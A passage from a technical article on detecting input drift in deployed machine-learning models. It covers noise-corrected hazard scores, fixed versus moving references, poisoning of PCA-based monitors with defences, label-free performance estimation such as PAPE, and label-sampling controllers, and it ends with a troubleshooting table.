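$$\mathbb{E}[d_A^\top d_B] = \|\delta\|^2.$$

For the hazard score, the corrected quantity is the average of $(J_f d_A)^\top(J_f d_B)$ over the readings. The Jacobian should come from separate readings if its dependence on the same noise could matter. Some of the products will be negative by chance, and the operator should keep these negative values when averaging several blocks, because replacing them with zero would bring back part of the floor.

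In the 128-feature example, the split-half product averages 0.25 with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Subtracting 0.32 from the ordinary squared length gives a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.06, but requires a reliable estimate of the noise covariance.

Distances between whole distributions have a similar bias. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common one, compares readings using a similarity function. The estimator in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) leaves out each reading's comparison with itself. If the similarity function is the ordinary inner product, this gives an unbiased estimate of $\|\delta\|^2$ for independent readings. The split-half product also leaves out these self-comparisons, but it uses only some of the remaining pairs.

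### How well the score predicts changes in risk

Landers tested whether the score in one block predicts the squared change in risk between that block and the next, $(r_{t+1} - r_t)^2$. The test used the models trained with the drift-aligned penalty and did not correct the scores for sampling noise. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings rather than values. The averages include the current block and those just before it.

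| Score | Air Quality | Tetouan |
|---|---|---|
| Squared speed | 0.169 | −0.339 |
| Sensitivity | −0.099 | 0.328 |
| Product (hazard score) | 0.044 | 0.218 |
| Product, two-block average | 0.307 | 0.305 |
| Product, three-block average | 0.353 | 0.335 |

Speed and sensitivity each correlate positively on one dataset and negatively on the other. Their product correlates positively on both, but on Air Quality the correlation is close to zero before averaging. Landers reports that averaging the product over two blocks beats speed alone on Air Quality, with a bootstrap 95% interval that excludes the speed-only estimate. But this compares an averaged product with an unaveraged speed. Averaging speed over two blocks as well would show how much of the advantage comes from the model's sensitivity.

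The Air Quality evidence is also weaker than the interval suggests, because the correlation comes from only about 16 pairs of a three-block average and a subsequent risk change. If the pairs were independent and the two quantities uncorrelated, the standard error would be about 0.25, which puts the observed correlation of 0.353 about 1.4 standard errors from zero. Neighbouring averages share blocks, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Using ten training seeds doesn't solve this problem because they all share the same drift record.

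Tetouan has six deployment blocks, which give at most five risk changes, and at most three of those follow a complete three-block average. With three pairs, a random ordering produces a perfect positive correlation one time in six. With five pairs, it produces a correlation of at least 0.9 about 4% of the time. The Tetouan values are therefore compatible with no relation, and the dataset cannot show which score is best. Landers treats the hazard score as a diagnostic for volatility, not as a validated alarm.

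A weak correlation is consistent with the Jacobian-velocity bound. The bound relates movement to the change in risk over the same period, but the test compares movement from the previous block to the current one with the change in risk over the next period. Even a perfect measure of current drift would fail this test if the drift stopped or changed direction. Averaging may help because it emphasises movement that persists. The test also squares the change in risk, which removes its sign, so a high hazard score could be followed by an improvement.

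### Movement outside the basis

A monitor with a fixed basis fails silently when the drift moves to new directions. If $V$ contains the first two sensors and the third begins to age, the movement inside the basis is zero and so is the score derived from it. The operator should therefore track two quantities for each difference:

$$H_{\text{in}} = \mathbb{E}\|J_fVV^\top d\|^2, \qquad H_{\text{out}} = \mathbb{E}\|J_f(I-VV^\top)d\|^2.$$

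Their sum is not the full hazard score, because the model's responses to the two parts can reinforce or offset each other. The operator should also calculate $\mathbb{E}\|J_fd\|^2$ from the whole difference and record the residual movement $\|(I-VV^\top)d\|^2$, even if the model barely responds to it now. A nonlinear model may become sensitive to those directions when its inputs reach another region.

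The full score needs no basis, but a basis reduces the noise. With four directions out of 128 and 800 readings per block, sampling noise adds an average of 0.01 to the squared movement inside the basis and 0.31 to the residual. After subtracting these averages, a shift of length 0.2 is almost six standard deviations above the noise if it lies inside the basis, but only about one if it lies outside, so detecting a new direction may take several blocks. If the shift continues, comparing blocks that are four apart multiplies its squared length by 16 without increasing the noise.

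Both scores use means, so neither can detect a change in spread such as the one caused by the loose connection described earlier. The monitor needs a separate check of the block covariances.

Even a full set of input monitors can miss a loss of performance. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation with 22 input features in which the model's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the unsupervised monitors gave a reliable signal. When labels were available immediately, an alarm for a precision drop of more than 5% went off soon after the decline began. When labels arrived with the delays realistic for mental-health outcomes, which are months to years, the alarm never went off during the simulation.

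*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports that pure concept shift, which unlabelled readings cannot reveal, produced exactly zero change in every proxy measure it evaluated.

### References that absorb slow drift

Engineers who monitor industrial processes with PCA have to choose between a fixed reference and one that follows the data. Li, Yue and colleagues point out in *Recursive PCA for adaptive process monitoring* that slow, normal process changes cause false alarms when the model is fixed. They therefore update the correlation matrix and principal components as new data arrive. But a harmful drift can be just as slow as a normal one, and the updated reference adapts to both.

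Suppose the mean of an ageing array moves by 0.05 every two weeks, and a monitor compares each two-week block with the average of the previous eight. The average lags the current block by 4.5 blocks, so the measured shift settles at $4.5 \times 0.05 = 0.225$. An exponentially weighted average with the same average lag gives the same value. Two years after training, the mean has moved by 2.6, but the measured shift is still 0.225, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.5 never goes off.

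*Process Monitoring Approach Using Fast Moving Window PCA* (Wang, Kruger and Irwin, 2005) describes a monitor that updates its model within a moving window but uses a version from several steps earlier as the reference for judging new data. This delay improves the detection of slow drift. In the example, delaying the reference by another 26 blocks, or one year, raises the measured shift to about 1.5. The delayed monitor still can't measure the total shift, because its reference eventually follows the drift too.

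The hazard score has the same limitation because it measures a rate. A slow, steady drift gives the same low score in every block while its effect on the model accumulates. An additional score based on the difference between the current mean and the training mean would show the accumulation. In the example, after two years, the squared movement since training is 2,704 times the squared movement of one step.

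Monitoring probably works best with both a moving reference to detect sudden changes and a fixed one to detect accumulated movement. Comparing each block with the same season of an earlier year can reduce the false alarms that Li and colleagues describe. The operator should reset the fixed reference only after using labels or reference samples to confirm that the new state is acceptable.

### Readings under someone else's control

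Someone who supplies part of the data can deliberately move the estimated subspace. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies this problem for an intrusion detector that learns a principal subspace from normal network data and flags deviations from it. An attacker who contaminates the training data can make the detector miss a later attack. The paper evaluates several ways of poisoning the data and develops a defence based on robust statistics, which limit the influence of unusual observations on the estimate.

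Drift estimates are vulnerable too, because squared differences count movements that cancel. Suppose 20 sites each supply 5% of the readings, and real ageing moves the overall mean by 0.3 per block. An attacker at one site alternately adds 4 to a feature in one block and subtracts 4 in the next. This shifts the overall mean between 0.2 and −0.2, so consecutive means differ by 0.4. Each step adds 0.16 to the squared differences, compared with 0.09 from ageing, so the false movement becomes the only direction in a rank-one basis. The attacker could also build up these changes over several months so that no single block stands out.

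Using each feature's median instead of its mean solves this version of the problem. For normal readings with variance 1, the median alternates by 0.13, and the false movement contributes 0.017. But if the attacker spreads the same shift equally over 16 features, each contaminated reading changes by only 1 in each feature. The medians then move almost as far as the means would and together contribute about 0.12, so the false direction still comes first. A robust method therefore has to treat all the features jointly.

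Comparing sources is a simpler defence when the operator knows where each reading came from. The average over all sites alternates by only 0.4, but the attacker's own average alternates by 8 along the chosen direction. Taking differences over an even number of blocks also cancels this pattern, though an attacker who knows the lag could choose a different pattern.

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) distinguishes poisoning from evasion, and describes evasion attacks that preserve the input distribution while the pattern of fraud changes. A robust subspace can't help against those attacks, because there is no input drift to find. The paper warns that poisoning can also make supervised detectors unreliable when labels arrive late.

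### Estimating performance without labels

The hazard score can't be converted directly into accuracy. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024; published at NeurIPS 2025) introduces probabilistic adaptive performance estimation (PAPE), which estimates accuracy and other measures for a binary classifier.

PAPE needs labelled reference cases from before the shift and unlabelled cases from deployment. It trains a classifier to separate the two groups, uses the classifier to estimate density ratios, and weights the reference cases by those ratios. It then fits a weighted calibration curve, which converts each of the monitored model's scores into the probability of a positive label without changing the model itself. If the model predicts "positive" and the curve gives 0.8, that prediction counts as 0.8 of a correct answer. The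 average of these amounts is the estimated accuracy.

The tests used 959 combinations of models and datasets from US census data, with 36,557 deployment samples of 2,000 cases each. Białek and colleagues divided each estimation error by the sampling variation of the performance measure. For accuracy, PAPE's mean scaled error was 0.97, compared with 1.04 for importance weighting and 1.62 for assuming that performance had not changed. The no-change assumption would have scored about 0.8 if the true performance had been stable. For the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of positives found, PAPE's error was 0.90, compared with 2.53 for the no-change assumption.

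These results are good, but three of the four authors work at NannyML, which sells model monitoring, and the conditions suit the method fairly well. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with PAPE, compared estimators on synthetic data. A simpler method based on average confidence often beat more complex ones, and the ranking depended heavily on the case. A newer method, *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), detected performance changes with a power of 0.848 under sparse covariate shift with a linear model, while the baselines, including two versions of SEES, scored about 0.14.

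PAPE assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but an ageing sensor usually changes it. In the earlier example with two equally common classes, the classifier had an error of 6.7%. If ageing shifts every reading by 1 along the direction that separates the classes, the error rises to 15.7%. PAPE would estimate an error of only 8.1%, even with perfect density ratios and calibration, because it would assign each new reading the label probabilities that the same reading had before the shift.

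The hazard score would rise under this shift because the readings move along a direction that affects the output. It would also rise if only the class mix changed, even though the classifier's error would stay at 6.7%. PAPE would give the correct error in that case because the example is symmetric. Neither monitor is reliable for both kinds of change, so a disagreement between them is a reason to collect labels.

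PAPE is the better choice when the operator wants to estimate the accuracy of a binary classifier, covariate shift is plausible, and there are many labelled reference cases with few features. It cannot handle inputs outside the range of the reference data, because the density ratios are undefined there. The hazard score also works for regression and is more useful for sensor drift with a known direction, as long as the operator can use reference samples to check whether an alarm matters.

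### Other unlabelled detectors

Tan and colleagues test for any change in the input distribution. Their method divides training, reference and new data into matching batches. For each batch, it computes the distance from the training data to the reference data and to the new data, then applies a paired t-test to the differences between the two distances. Some distances are positive even for two samples from the same distribution, and taking the difference cancels this baseline. Working in batches also takes much less computation than a permutation test that recomputes a distance on the full data for every permutation.

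In simulations with 100 features and 5,000 readings per set, the recommended batch size is one to two times the number of batches, for example 50 batches of 100 readings each. The test suits large logs in which the form of the change is unknown. It assumes independent readings, and a small p-value does not show whether the model is affected.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses disagreement between models to ignore harmless changes. During training, its method, D3M, fits a distribution over the weights of a classifier's last layer instead of a single set. For each batch of unlabelled inputs, it draws several alternative sets of predictions, measures the share of each set that disagrees with the deployed model, and keeps the largest. It raises an alarm if this share exceeds a high percentile of the values from held-out data collected before deployment. The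 operator does not have to keep the training data.

D3M is attractive for classifiers when avoiding false alarms is important, but an existing model would need a suitable last layer. Its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift. For example, an ageing sensor could move many readings well past the decision boundary, where the alternative classifiers agree on the wrong label.

### From an alarm to an action

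A small random sample of labels can answer many of these questions. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) uses such samples to calculate an upper bound on the model's current risk. If the bound is below a chosen limit, the controller allows corrections that need few resources, such as recalibration. If it is above the limit, the model abstains or hands cases to a person, and the controller escalates to rollback or retraining.

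For a single check with $n$ labels and a loss between 0 and 1, a standard bound adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to the observed average loss, where $\alpha$ is the allowed probability of failure. If five of 100 predictions are wrong and $\alpha$ is 5%, the upper bound on the error rate is 17%. At the same observed error rate, the operator needs about 600 labels to lower the bound to 10%. Repeated checks need a wider bound, which Lamaakal and colleagues provide.

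The labels must come from a random sample of the live inputs. Exposing a sensor array to a few known gases can show whether the sensors have aged, but it doesn't bound the error on the gases the array normally measures. Laboratory analysis of randomly chosen air samples would bound that error, but it would cost more.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises when a block contains fewer readings | Sampling noise | Calculate split-half products | Use the corrected score and combine short blocks |
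| Movement inside the basis falls while residual movement rises | A stale basis or a new drift direction | Estimate the direction from recent blocks and test it on held-out days | Update the monitoring basis; consider retraining if the model responds to the new direction |
| The sensitivity is almost zero along the penalised directions, but the output still moves | The monitor reuses an inaccurate training basis | Calculate the score from the latest whole difference | Give the monitor its own rolling estimate |
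| The score stays low while the distance from the training mean grows | Slow drift that the moving reference absorbs | Compare with a fixed reference from the same season | Measure reference samples, then recalibrate or retrain if necessary |
| The mean stays the same, but errors or extreme readings increase | A change in spread, such as a loose connection | Compare block variances and covariances | Inspect the sensor and add a covariance monitor |
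| One site causes most of the movement | Faulty or manipulated readings | Compare the movement of each site | Quarantine that site's data and recompute the basis |
| The score is high, but accuracy on recent labels is unchanged | Harmless drift or a change in the class mix | Label a larger random sample and check the class shares | Keep the model and continue monitoring |
| PAPE reports little change, but the hazard score is high | Sensor ageing, or movement that barely affects accuracy | Measure reference samples and label random live cases | Correct the sensors if they have aged; otherwise decide from the labelled error |
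| Labelled accuracy falls without any input drift | A change in the relation between inputs and labels | Label more random live cases | Hand uncertain cases to a person and retrain with new labels |
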